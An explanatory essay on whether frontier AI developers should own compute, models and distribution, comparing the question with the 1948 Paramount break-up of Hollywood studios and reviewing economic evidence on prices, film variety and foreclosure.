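# Should frontier AI developers be allowed to integrate compute, models and distribution?

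## What would it mean to let one company own compute, models and distribution?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. To train a model and run it for millions of people, a developer needs compute, which means chips and the data centres that house them. To earn money from the model, it needs distribution, which means the apps, operating systems, search engines, office software and other channels through which people use it. A developer can rent compute from one company and reach users through another, or it can own both compute and distribution. Google comes close to owning everything it needs. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares economic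 policy), describes how Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Google Search and Android phones.

Economists call it vertical integration when one firm owns successive stages of supply. Many businesses do this, usually without controversy, such as a bakery that owns its shop. It becomes contentious when a company is powerful at one stage and its rivals depend on it there, and in AI several stages have only a few suppliers.

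### One question, four layers

Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT for a recipe on their phone. OpenAI owns the app, though it probably reached the phone through an app store run by Apple or Google. The app sends the question to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which writes the reply. For most of ChatGPT's history, its models have run in data centres belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which rents out computing power. The machines there need chips that can do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using equipment that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Sitaraman and Narechania trace a ChatGPT prompt down the same chain in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, and put the price of one ASML machine at $150 million to $200 million.

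According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI had relied almost exclusively on Nvidia until it recently began using chips from a smaller company, Cerebras, to answer queries. In June 2026 it was testing a chip of its own design, which it planned to use for customers' questions later in the year. In October it was planning to buy chips from Google, its direct rival in chatbots, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*. Someone asking a chatbot a question cannot tell whose chips were used to answer it.

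Chips, cloud computing, models and applications are the four layers of what the industry calls the AI stack. "Compute" covers the first two, but usually not the manufacture of chips. TSMC has more than 80% of advanced AI chip fabrication, so a developer that "owns its compute" has designed its chips and built its data centres, but still relies on another company's factory to make the chips. "Distribution" covers applications and the channels that lead to them. Many businesses never open a chatbot. Their own software calls a model through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets one program use another. Others buy through the online marketplaces that cloud companies run, and owning a good model does not by itself give a developer those customers. In 2026 OpenAI launched offers on the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Oracle. Its partnerships chief told Haranas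 (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*, that it did so because those companies have large, loyal sets of customers who have already committed big budgets to them.

### Ownership, stakes and contracts

If Anthropic bought OpenAI, that would be horizontal integration, a merger of rivals at the same stage of the supply chain. If Nvidia bought Anthropic, that would be vertical integration, a merger of companies at different stages. Competition authorities have traditionally worried more about horizontal mergers because each one removes a competitor, whereas a vertical merger leaves the number of competitors at each stage unchanged. *Competition Notions in the World of AI* gives the standard view that vertical integration is generally less likely to harm competition and can lower prices.

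The companies make a similar case themselves. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled its chip, it argued that a company working across the stack can tune every layer, from chip to product, to make its models faster, more reliable and cheaper to use. Chip designers who know what the next model will look like can design for it, while an outside supplier has to guess or wait for the developer to share its plans.

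Full ownership is the strongest way to tie two layers together, but much of the AI industry uses weaker ties. Anyone drafting a rule about integration has to decide which of those ties it should cover.

A parent company that owns all three layers can give each of them orders. It decides which products get scarce chips, what its own divisions pay, and what outsiders may buy. It keeps the profit from every layer, and its control doesn't expire with a contract.

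A minority stake gives the holder a share of the other company's profits and perhaps some influence, but not control. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. Google therefore gains when Anthropic does well, even when Anthropic takes customers from Gemini. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) reports competition officials' concern that such holdings could weaken competition or influence who gets access to what.

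A long-term contract involves no shared ownership, but an exclusive one can shut competitors out about as well as ownership can, for as long as it lasts. In November 2026 OpenAI signed for 457 megawatts of computing capacity from TensorWave over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). At full use, that is about as much electricity as 365,000 American homes use. OpenAI also buys from several other suppliers, so the deal secures capacity without binding it to one seller. Its early arrangement with Microsoft was much tighter, because for several years from 2019 Azure was the only cloud on which OpenAI could develop its models.

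Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI also shows that these ties can form and loosen separately. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's technology would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud. Azure remained OpenAI's primary cloud, with new products arriving there first in most cases. Microsoft also kept its shares, a 27% stake according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Under a strict ownership test, Microsoft is not integrated with OpenAI, but it is fairly heavily integrated if the test is how much the two companies' fortunes depend on each other.

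Jackson and Hogg credit partnerships with giving young developers compute without their having to raise the money for data centres, and with giving cloud companies a dependable customer, which makes it safer to build more. They also point out that these deals often stop short of a full merger and combine a small stake with a wider set of agreements, so looking at any one part can understate how close the companies are.

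### Shutting rivals out, and two ways to stop it

Foreclosure means denying or worsening rivals' access to an input they need or to customers they must reach. Self-preferencing means favouring one's own product over competitors' on a service that both depend on, as when a search engine puts its own shopping results on top. Enough self-preferencing amounts to foreclosure.

A company that owns compute, models and distribution could disadvantage rivals without refusing outright to sell to them. Demand for AI chips often exceeds supply, so a company's place in the queue can matter as much as the price. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) recounts a US Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud provider gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve a model developer. The provider had partnered with that developer but did not own it. Another method is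 the margin squeeze, which appears among the abuses in the European Commission's *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026). A dominant company sells rivals an input at a high price and its own finished product at a low one, so that rivals who buy the input cannot make a profit. A developer could in principle do this by pricing its API high and its chatbot subscription low.

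Companies often have little to gain from turning away paying customers, which is the main reason economists are relaxed about most vertical mergers. But Jackson and Hogg note that in fast-moving markets, foreclosure can be worth a short-term loss if it leaves the company with weaker rivals later.

Governments have two broad ways to respond. Structural separation is a rule or order that forbids one firm to own two specified stages of supply. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest separating the cloud from the layers above it, so that a company could rent out computing power or make models and apps, but not both. A conduct rule restricts how a firm behaves without limiting what it owns. For example, English courts have required innkeepers to serve customers even-handedly since at least the fourteenth century, and lawmakers later applied similar duties to railways and telephone companies. Ramzanali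 and Rajan want a neutrality rule for AI. A developer that sells API access could still charge more for faster service, but it could not unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or quality among similar customers, including its own apps.

Their main example shows how differently the two approaches work. Windsurf, a start-up, made a coding tool that ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off its access to Claude models within five days. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic also had its own competing tool, Claude Code.

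A neutrality rule would have required Anthropic to keep serving Windsurf. A structural separation of models from applications would have prevented the dispute, because Anthropic could not have owned Claude Code and OpenAI could not have bid for Windsurf. But it would also have barred OpenAI from owning ChatGPT. That is a lot to give up, so the choice of which two layers to separate matters as much as the decision to separate at all.

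Separation has a large practical advantage over neutrality rules, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business. To enforce neutrality, the regulator has to find out whether a customer's slow answers came from a busy data centre or a deliberate choice, and whether two customers were really alike. Even charging everyone the same price can put outsiders at a disadvantage. If an integrated company sets a high price for all customers, its own app division's payments stay within the company, while outside customers bear the full cost.

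### What people worry about

The most familiar concern is that a company owning several layers could weaken competition, leaving customers with higher prices, worse service or less choice and making it harder for newcomers to enter. Current figures are mixed. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. It finds much less change in cloud computing and chips. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Even if models are cheap now, competition could weaken later if every developer has to rent computing power from the same few companies, some of which make models themselves.

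Separating the layers could also raise or lower the money and time that developers put into safety, which includes testing models before release, protecting them from theft, and researching how to keep them under control. A rich integrated company can spend more on this work, but integration doesn't ensure that it will. In the cycle that OpenAI describes, better products bring in revenue that the company reinvests in the next generation of infrastructure. How much of its profit goes to safety is a separate decision.

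Integration could also concentrate control, leaving fewer people to decide what powerful systems do and who may use them. Sitaraman and Narechania worry about private power accumulating in a few hands, along with lobbying strength and influence over public information. Even a company that charged low prices and treated its customers well could leave a few executives with a great deal of unchecked power, especially if no outside supplier could refuse to supply it.

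Easing one of these concerns can worsen another. Suppose three companies each own data centres, a frontier model and a popular app, and a court orders each one to sell its data centres. There are now six companies but still only three frontier developers, so competition to build better models hasn't changed yet. It changes if the data-centre companies, with no model of their own to favour, start renting to anybody who can pay, and two newcomers catch up. Customers can then choose from five developers, prices probably fall, and control is spread somewhat more widely. But every developer now has closer rivals and lower profits, so it would lose more customers by holding a model back for three months of testing, and it has less money to pay the testers.

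The safety effect could run the other way. A company has a reason to avoid a public disaster if its customers can leave easily, and an independent data-centre company could refuse to run a model it thought reckless. We can't tell from the imaginary case which effect is larger, because that is a question of fact.

Conduct rules involve a similar conflict. Ramzanali and Rajan would let developers refuse customers who break the law or create security risks. The developer would naturally be the one to judge what counts as a security risk, but it may be competing with the customer it is judging. A narrow exception would force careful developers to serve customers they distrust, while a broad one would let developers use safety as an excuse to cut off companies like Windsurf.

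The American film industry is a useful comparison because it was integrated, then separated, then allowed to integrate again. The big Hollywood studios made films, distributed them and owned many of the best cinemas. The Paramount decrees, court orders issued from 1948 to 1952, made five of them sell those cinemas, and decades later a court lifted the restrictions. Prices and competitors can be compared at each stage, so the evidence is mainly about competition. It shows very little about how separation affects safety, because a bad film could do little worse than lose its investors' money and disappoint its audience.

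## Why were the film studios broken up, and what did the courts order?

American film companies came to own cinemas because film-makers and cinema owners each worried about depending on the other. In 1916 Adolph Zukor merged his Famous Players company with Jesse Lasky's studio and took control of Paramount, the distributor that had rented both companies' films to cinemas. With so many popular stars in one company, Zukor could raise his prices and make cinemas take his weaker films along with Mary Pickford's. In 1917 a group of large cinema owners responded by forming First National, which bought films for its members and soon financed new ones. According to the trial findings in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* (1947), Paramount had no cinemas before the autumn of 1917. After First National took the Strand, a large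 cinema on Broadway, Paramount bought some to secure outlets.

Other companies also came to both make films and own cinemas. Loew's, a cinema chain, bought the Metro and Goldwyn studios in the 1920s and made films as MGM. Warner Bros. started by making films and bought a big cinema chain in 1928. By the late 1930s five companies made films, distributed them and owned cinemas: Paramount, Loew's, Warner, Twentieth Century-Fox and RKO. The courts called them the majors. Columbia and Universal made and distributed films but had no cinemas, and United Artists only distributed. Together the eight supplied more than 95% of the higher-grade films shown in leading cinemas, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Motion of the United States* (2019), the filing in which the government asked to end the decrees.

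In July 1938 the Justice Department sued all eight under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, as well as monopolising a market or trying to.

### How the system kept independent cinemas down

In the 1930s, a new film played first at a few cinemas that charged the highest prices. This first run earned the most because most people went within a few weeks of release. The film then moved to cheaper cinemas for a second run, and on to a third or fourth. The distributors decided which cinemas got which run. They gave nearly all the majors' own cinemas the first run and most independents the later ones.

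The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* (1948) defined a clearance as the period that had to pass between runs of a film in a particular area or at named cinemas. A clearance could be unreasonable because it lasted too long, or because it protected a cinema from others that didn't really compete with it. Modern accounts sometimes describe clearances as exclusive territories rather than waiting periods. For example, Torres (2020), in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*, the order that ended the decrees, summarised the forbidden kind as exclusive licences covering overly broad areas.

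The distributors also wrote minimum ticket prices into their licences, even when they rented out a film for a flat fee, and set the highest prices for the first run. Hand (1949), writing for the three-judge trial court in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*, explained that a major usually had its own cinemas, and a cheaper independent nearby would draw customers away from them. The three smaller defendants had no cinemas but imposed minimum prices when they licensed films to the majors' cinemas.

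These rules had much more effect together than separately. An independent owner who built a better cinema than the Warner house down the street couldn't count on getting the first run, because some licences ranked cinemas by who operated them, regardless of size, comfort or location. He couldn't make up for showing films late by cutting his prices, because the licence set a minimum. Switching distributors wouldn't help much, since all eight used much the same system. The trial court concluded that owners like him had no reasonable chance to improve their position by building or improving cinemas.

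Every defendant except United Artists also practiced block booking, which meant licensing some films only if the cinema took others, often before the films had been made. The U.S. Supreme Court objected that this stopped rivals from bidding for films individually and let studios use the appeal of good films to sell poor ones. Block booking also took up screen time that cinemas could have given to independent producers. The Court banned only the refusal to license one film unless the cinema took another, so studios could still license films in groups to cinemas that wanted them.

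Circuit dealing meant licensing a film to a whole chain of cinemas in a single contract. In one version, which Paramount and RKO used, the chain paid a percentage of what the film earned nationally and divided the cost and the playing time among its cinemas as it liked. An owner with one cinema never got the chance to bid for the film in his town. A chain could also use its power in towns where it had the only cinema to get better terms in towns where it had competitors. Large chains got other favours, such as lower rent when they showed two films on one ticket. Some of these chains were independent of the studios, so whether a cinema owner gained or lost from these practices depended partly on size.

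### What "70% of first-run cinemas" counts

The best-known figure in the case is that the five major studios wholly or partly owned at least 70% of the first-run cinemas in the 92 American cities with more than 100,000 people. This is the five companies' combined share of cinemas, not of tickets sold, seats or revenue.

The majors had a much smaller share of all cinemas, with interests in 3,137 of the country's 18,076 in 1945, or about 17%. Paramount had the most, with nearly 8% of the total, and Loew's had 135, less than 1%. But the majors' 17% paid 45% of the domestic film rent that the eight distributors collected, which shows how much more the better cinemas earned.

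The U.S. Department of Justice wrongly stated in 2019 that the majors controlled 70% of national box-office receipts. The page it cited from the 1948 opinion includes the first-run figure and the 45% figure, but not that claim.

The 70% is also an overall figure, and the majors' share varied a lot between cities. In 38 of the 92 there was no independent first-run cinema, and in four the majors had no cinemas. In the other 50, independents had some first-run cinemas, but in most of those cities the larger share of the defendants' films opened in the majors' cinemas.

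### Why the studios had to work together

The five major studios mostly didn't compete hard with each other. Judge Hand counted 834 towns of under 100,000 people where the majors had cinemas, and in about 92% of them only one major was present. Some cinemas that should have competed were in pools, whose owners ran them as a unit and shared the profits.

The majors also depended on each other's films and cinemas. In the 1943–44 season Paramount released 31 features, Warner 19 and RKO 38. Hardly any cinema could fill its programme from one distributor, so Paramount needed films from studios such as Warner, which in turn relied on Paramount's cinemas as outlets. In Chicago, where Paramount dominated the first run, the other majors opened their films in its cinemas, and Paramount showed its films in theirs elsewhere.

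New York shows how settled these arrangements were. Loew's and RKO both had neighbourhood cinemas there showing films on the same run, but they had divided up the supply. Loew's showed its own films and those of Paramount, United Artists and Columbia, while RKO showed its own and those of Fox and Warner. They split Universal's between them. Even when Paramount had a long dispute with Loew's over rent, it never offered its films to RKO, and RKO never asked for them.

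### What the Supreme Court decided in 1948

In its first ruling, in 1946, the trial court found that the defendants had conspired to fix prices, runs and clearances, but it refused to make the majors sell their cinemas. It thought a sale too harsh and expected new owners to give the public worse service for some years. It also rejected the charge that the studios had monopolised film production, and the government did not appeal on that point.

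The trial court ordered distributors to offer each film cinema by cinema and license it to the highest responsible bidder, a remedy that resembled the neutrality rules some people now propose for AI. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld nearly all the findings of wrongdoing but threw out the bidding system. Bids would be hard to compare, since one cinema might offer a flat fee and a short clearance, and another a share of receipts and a longer clearance. Distributors could favour their friends when choosing between bids, and judges who made the choice instead would end up running the film business. Justice William Douglas wrote that "the judiciary is unsuited to affairs of business management." Bidding would also favour the richest cinema owners, who were the defendants and the big chains, and the majors could keep their own films out of the auction for cinemas that they wholly or almost wholly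 owned. Associations of independent cinemas opposed the plan, and so by then did the Justice Department, which had apparently suggested it.

The government wanted the Court to go much further and hold that it was illegal in itself for one company to make, distribute and show films, but a majority refused. It ruled that integration was illegal if it was a scheme to gain control of an appreciable part of the market and suppress competition, rather than a way to meet legitimate business needs. Integration was also illegal if it gave a company the power to exclude competitors and the company intended to use that power, even if it hadn't done so yet. Past use of the power was strong evidence of intent.

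The Supreme Court upheld an order ending the majors' joint ownership of cinemas with each other, but it sent the question of whether each major had to give up its own cinemas back to the trial court. It did not ban studios from owning cinemas, although *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters* (La Croix, 2023) says the Court found that owning a chain of cinemas broke the antitrust laws.

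The Supreme Court sent the question of a break-up back to the trial court for several reasons. The trial court had relied on competitive bidding as a substitute for a break-up, and the Supreme Court had struck down the bidding requirement. The trial court had also found no monopoly because the majors owned only a sixth of all cinemas, but the dispute was about the market for first-run showings. It had asked whether any company intended to build a national monopoly, although it is enough that a monopoly follows inevitably from what a company does. Finally, it had not worked out which cinemas the majors had gained through the conspiracy, and they would keep those gains if the court only banned the illegal practices.

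Justice Felix Frankfurter disagreed with most of this. The trial judges had spent more than a year on the case, and he saw no reason to think the Supreme Court understood the film business better than they did.

### How a conspiracy became a reason to separate

In July 1949 the trial court changed its mind and ordered a separation. The studios seemed to have wanted outlets for their films and films for their cinemas, and Hand did not find that they had bought cinemas as part of a plan to control the market. He also did not find that they had agreed to divide the country among themselves, since some had competed to buy the same chains.

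Integration was illegal because of its role in the conspiracy. Owning cinemas gave the majors both a reason to fix prices and runs and something to trade with each other. Hand wrote that the test was whether there was "a close relationship between the vertical integration and the illegal practices." He added that an integrated company could break the antitrust laws without its integration becoming illegal.

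He then judged the majors' power as a group. The trial court had earlier thought it should consider them separately, but the conspiracy allowed it to combine their shares. Together they had 70% of first-run cinemas in the big cities, about 60% in cities of 25,000 to 100,000 people, and around 73% of domestic film rent, excluding Westerns. In the 1943–44 season they had a monopoly on the first run of their own films in about 43 of the 92 big cities. None of the five had anything close to this position nationally on its own.

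Because the judgment was against companies that acted jointly, it doesn't show whether a court would have broken up an integrated studio that acted alone. Such a studio would have had a harder time excluding competitors. If Loew's alone had refused to supply an independent cinema, the owner could have booked films from seven other distributors, provided they offered him decent terms. The Supreme Court's second test, the power to exclude competitors plus the intent to do so, could apply to one company, but neither court had to decide how it would apply to a studio with no partners.

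Integration made the collusion worthwhile, so the studios' ownership of cinemas was not incidental to the offence. A distributor gains a lot from keeping an independent's tickets expensive if it owns a cinema across the road, but little if it owns no cinemas. The smaller defendants fit this account fairly well, since they imposed minimum prices on behalf of the majors' cinemas.

The economist Hanssen is more sceptical. He argues that the courts' theory was circular, because it held that the studios shut rivals out of cinemas to protect a monopoly in film-making, and that this monopoly let them shut rivals out of cinemas. He grants that newer theories of foreclosure are stronger, but thinks most of them don't fit the facts. His criticism applies mainly to the charge that the cinemas gave the studios power over film-making, which the trial court had rejected. It weakens the findings on fixed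 prices and clearances less, since those practices restricted competition between cinemas whatever happened in production.

Hand reasoned that just ordering the studios to stop wouldn't work. An order to license fairly would raise the same problem as the auctions, because somebody would have to judge whether each refusal was honest. The studios had abused their discretion to refuse to license films before, and would be tempted to do so again as long as they had cinemas to favour. They argued that they had already changed their licensing and that their hold on the first run had weakened. Hand answered that they could rebuild that hold through the conspiracy if they stayed integrated.

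### What each company had to do

Two of the five majors settled before the court decided whether to force a separation. RKO agreed to separate in November 1948 and Paramount in March 1949. The other three kept litigating, lost, and received a decree in February 1950. Each later negotiated its own settlement to replace it.

| Company | Orders | Had to give up its cinemas? | Film company needed court approval to buy cinemas later? |
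|---|---|---|---|
| RKO | Consent, November 1948 | Yes | No |
| Paramount | Consent, March 1949 | Yes | No |
| Warner | Decree, February 1950; consent, January 1951 | Yes | Yes |
| Fox | Decree, February 1950; consent, June 1951 | Yes | Yes |
| Loew's | Decree, February 1950; consent, February 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| Columbia, Universal, United Artists | Decree, February 1950 | Had none | No |

The differences in the last column are an accident of timing. RKO and Paramount settled before the court wrote the approval rule, so their decrees never included it. Paramount's film company could therefore buy cinemas without asking a judge, though it could not try to control the cinema company it had just given up. That cinema company did need approval to expand. Warner, Fox and Loew's had to show that buying cinemas would not unreasonably restrain competition.

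*United States v. Paramount Pictures Inc. et al* (1949), a judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, gave Paramount a year to split into a film company and a cinema company with no directors or staff in common. Paramount also had to give up its interests in at least 774 cinemas, many of which it owned with local partners. Giving up these cinemas was meant to create competition for the ones the new company kept, because a chain with a monopoly in its town would keep it under a new owner.

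Splitting the company would by itself have left the same shareholders owning both halves, so a bank held the cinema company's shares as trustee. Shareholders received certificates that they could exchange for shares after filing an affidavit. Until they did, the trustee held back at least half of their dividends, and after about five years it would sell any remaining shares to people with no stake in the film company. Under Warner's settlement, according to TIME, the Warner brothers and their relatives could hold shares in only one of the two new companies.

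All eight defendants, including the three that had never owned a cinema, also had to change how they licensed films. The decrees banned minimum ticket prices, excessive clearances, block booking and circuit dealing. Distributors had to license each film cinema by cinema, on the merits, without favouring affiliated cinemas or big chains. The courts therefore combined separation with a conduct rule requiring neutrality.

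### Nearly twenty years from start to finish

In November 1940 the five majors, but not the other three defendants, accepted an interim consent decree. It set up arbitration for disputes with cinemas for a three-year test period. The decree decided no legal questions and contained no admission of guilt. When the three years were up, the government went back to court and asked for a trial of all eight defendants, which began in October 1945.

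The government filed its original petition in July 1938, but the exact day is uncertain. The two decrees in *United States v. Loew's Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1950) carry the same date but give different days for the petition, one 20 July and the other 29 July.

The orders took years to carry out. The 1950 decree gave Warner, Fox and Loew's three years to separate, and the later settlements changed those deadlines. The Independent Exhibitors Film Bulletin (1951) reported that Warner would have 27 months to split and would have to sell at least 55 cinemas, possibly as many as 80. Loew's did not sign its settlement until 1952. The companies kept selling cinemas until about 1957, nearly two decades after the government first sued.

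## What did the break-up do to prices, films and rivals?

Americans bought about 3.35 billion tickets to indoor cinemas in 1948, the year of the Supreme Court's ruling, and about 1 billion in 1958, soon after the studios finished selling their cinemas. *The Paramount Decrees Reconsidered* (Conant, 1982) attributes the fall to television and other new pastimes. Ticket prices, the number of films and the fortunes of independent companies also changed in those ten years, but it is hard to say how much the break-up caused these changes because most of the audience was leaving anyway.

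Economists have kept studying the question, partly because of an argument that Joseph Spengler published in 1950. It implies that separating the studios from their cinemas would raise ticket prices.

### Why two owners can charge more than one

Double marginalisation is the higher price that results when two companies with market power each add a mark-up to the same product. Suppose a town has one cinema, supplied by one distributor. If a ticket costs P cents, 100 − P people buy one, so 40 people come at 60 cents and 20 at 80 cents. Each customer costs 20 cents to serve.

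If one company owns both businesses, its profit is (P − 20) × (100 − P). This is highest at a price of 60 cents, halfway between the 20 cents each customer costs and the 100 cents at which nobody comes. The company sells 40 tickets and makes 40 cents on each, for a profit of 1,600 cents. Customers gain too, because most of them would have paid more than 60 cents. Their total gain, called consumer surplus, is half of 40 × 40, or 800 cents.

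If the company is split into a distributor and a cinema, the distributor pays the 20 cents and charges the cinema a wholesale price for every ticket sold. The cinema treats that wholesale price as its cost, so it sets its own price halfway between the wholesale price and 100 cents. The distributor can predict this, and it earns most by charging 60 cents. The cinema then charges 80 cents and sells 20 tickets. The distributor makes 800 cents and the cinema 400, so total profit falls to 1,200 cents and consumer surplus to 200.

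If the cinema cut its price to 70 cents, it would sell ten more tickets. The distributor's profit would rise by 400 cents, but the cinema's would fall by 100. A single owner would make the cut because its total profit would rise by 300 cents.

Film distributors usually took a percentage of the cinema's receipts, though, rather than charging by the ticket (Silver 2010, *Economic Effects of Vertical Disintegration*, a dissertation at the London School of Economics). Suppose the distributor takes 30%, roughly its share in the 1930s, and the cinema pays the 20 cents per customer. The cinema now charges about 64 cents. This is slightly too high, because the cinema bears the whole cost of each extra customer but keeps only 70% of what the customer pays.

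| | One owner | Two owners, wholesale price | Two owners, 30% of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket price (cents) | 60 | 80 | about 64 |
| Tickets sold | 40 | 20 | about 36 |
| Combined profit (cents) | 1,600 | 1,200 | about 1,580 |
| Consumer surplus (cents) | 800 | 200 | about 640 |

Even this small difference disappears if an extra customer costs nothing, which is nearly true when a cinema has empty seats. The cinema and the distributor then both want the largest possible receipts, so they prefer the same ticket price. A flat rental does not affect the ticket price either, because the cinema owes the same amount however many people come. If the break-up raised prices in this way, the rise was probably much smaller than in the textbook example.

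### What happened to ticket prices

The main test is Gil (2015), *Does Vertical Integration Decrease Prices*, which uses data on prices, receipts and ownership for 393 cinemas in 26 cities from 1945 to 1955, collected from the film trade paper *Variety*. Studio-owned cinemas charged lower prices than the others and sold more tickets. Prices also rose more slowly while studios owned the cinemas than after the separation. Gil thinks double marginalisation explains the pattern. The case is a fitting test of that theory because, as Gil points out, Spengler had Paramount in mind when he wrote. In a 2012 seminar abstract, Gil called the loss to consumers "sizable", based on a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Gil has published the data.

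This is the best evidence that the break-up hurt filmgoers, but there are other possible explanations. The studios chose which cinemas to own, and a very large cinema has more seats to fill, so it might charge less and sell more whoever owned it. Comparing each cinema with itself before and after the separation deals with that problem, but the decrees also ended minimum prices, block booking and long clearances in the same few years. The minimum prices could also have distorted the comparison with independents, because the studios' licences may have stopped some independents from charging less.

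A second doubt is whether the studios' cinemas ever avoided the double mark-up. A company can avoid it only on its own films, and *Vertical Integration during the Hollywood Studio Era* (Hanssen, 2010) found that most studio-owned cinemas mainly showed other companies' films. In 23 Warner cinemas in Wisconsin, Warner's films took up only 16% of the days. An earlier version of the paper also cites testimony that studios negotiated with their own cinemas as if they were "strangers," and that many cinema managers' pay depended on their own cinema's profits. A manager paid that way has little reason to cut prices for the distributor's benefit.

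However, Gil's cinemas may have been unusual, because *Variety*'s weekly reports covered the "movie palaces," huge city-centre cinemas that showed almost nothing but their owner's films before general release. In the 1937–38 season, the Capitol, the Paramount and the Strand in Manhattan showed only their own studios' films before general release. Double marginalisation is a sensible explanation for lower prices at such cinemas. But palaces were only about 5% of the majors' cinemas, so their prices would tell us little about the rest, such as the Warner cinema in Appleton, Wisconsin.

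The national average ticket price that Silver uses rose from 39.8 cents in 1945 to 43.3 cents in 1948 and 53.1 cents in 1955, which is just under 3% a year both before and after the ruling. That doesn't fit the claim by the Cato Institute (2022), an American libertarian think tank, that ticket prices "soared" after the ruling. Cato also says television cannot explain the rise, presumably because a new competitor should push prices down. Wholesale prices rose by about 52% from 1945 to 1948 but by only 6% from 1948 to 1955, so tickets became cheaper relative to other goods before the ruling and more expensive after it.

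### Television, suburbs and a tax cut

Television can raise the average ticket price even if no cinema charges more. Imagine ten cinemas with equal audiences, five charging 60 cents and five charging 30. The average is 45 cents. If two of the cheap ones close because of television, the average rises to almost 49 cents. Something like this happened. Hanssen reports that the number of indoor cinemas fell by 17% between 1948 and 1955, and that the smaller cinemas, which used to show films later and at lower prices, either upgraded or disappeared.

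A tax change also complicates the figures. The federal government charged a 20% tax on cinema tickets during the war and for some years afterwards, and Silver puts its repeal in 1953. In his series, the average price rose by 4.2 cents in the five years to 1953 and by 5.6 cents in the next two. If the series excludes the tax, much of the later rise could be money that cinemas kept instead of passing to the government, and filmgoers may have paid about the same as before.

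Families were also moving to the suburbs, away from the city-centre cinemas that had been the studios' best assets. According to Conant, 38% of the indoor cinemas operating in 1972 dated from after 1954, and essentially all of those were in suburbs. The slump had started before the ruling. Hanssen quotes a film historian who dates Hollywood's ten-year recession from 1947, when few homes had a television.

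Comparing 1945 with 1955 can't separate the effects of the break-up from any of this. A better method compares each cinema with itself over time, then subtracts any change that all cinemas shared in a given year. If television cut every cinema's prices by 5% in 1951, that 5% is subtracted. Cinemas also separated from their studios at different times, so those that had already separated can be compared with those that hadn't.

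This method still fails if television or suburban growth hurt some cinemas more than others. Studios owned many big city-centre cinemas, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of suburban growth for the effect of a change in ownership. Data from the 1930s avoid the problem of television, but they show only how the integrated studios worked, not what happened when they split.

### Which films the cinemas showed

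Gil's *The Impact of Bundling on Product Variety* applies the better method to more than 142,000 observations from the same 393 cinemas. After the separation, cinemas that had belonged to a studio showed proportionally fewer of that studio's films and more of its competitors' films. Independent cinemas didn't change which studios' films they showed, according to another summary by Gil. The number of films per cinema also rose after 1949, which Gil thinks may be a benefit of banning block booking.

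The behaviour of independent cinemas suggests that ownership mattered more than block booking. Independents were the ones that had to accept unwanted films, so a ban on block booking should have changed what they showed. Separating the studios from their cinemas seems to have made much more difference than the ban, because those cinemas no longer had a parent company to favour.

Hanssen studied whether ownership also affected how quickly cinemas could drop flops. Cinemas had to book films before anyone knew how popular they would be. Dropping a flop early helped the cinema but cost the film's distributor some rental income. Hanssen argues that the majors let each other do this because they all owned cinemas. If a Warner cinema dropped a Paramount flop, Paramount's cinemas could do the same with Warner's flops.

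He tested this with booking sheets from the 23 Warner cinemas in Wisconsin, which list how long each film was supposed to run and how long it did run. Of 1,950 screenings in the 1937–38 season, 257 ended before the contract allowed. Among the five majors' films, 16% of screenings ended early, compared with 6% for the three distributors without cinemas. The gap was still 7 to 10 percentage points after he accounted for factors such as a film's cost and quality.

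The standard contract had a penalty for ending a run early, equal to 65% of the last day's rental. In a sample of cases, changing the film raised that day's receipts by an average of 17% of a normal day's takings, but paying the penalty would have left the cinema worse off. Cinemas changed films early anyway, so distributors probably often waived the penalty. Independent cinemas had less freedom. Hanssen compared the schedules that seven Manhattan independents listed in the Sunday *New York Times* with what they showed during the week. Only about 3% of runs ended early, with no difference between the majors' films and the others. Instead, the independents often brought popular films back a month or two later, which the Warner cinemas didn't do.

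The evidence is good but covers only one company's cinemas in one state for one season. The studios with cinemas also differed more from one another than the averages imply. Only 8% of screenings of MGM's films ended early, the same as for United Artists, even though MGM's parent company owned cinemas. RKO and Warner, at 24% and 23%, account for much of the gap between studios with and without cinemas.

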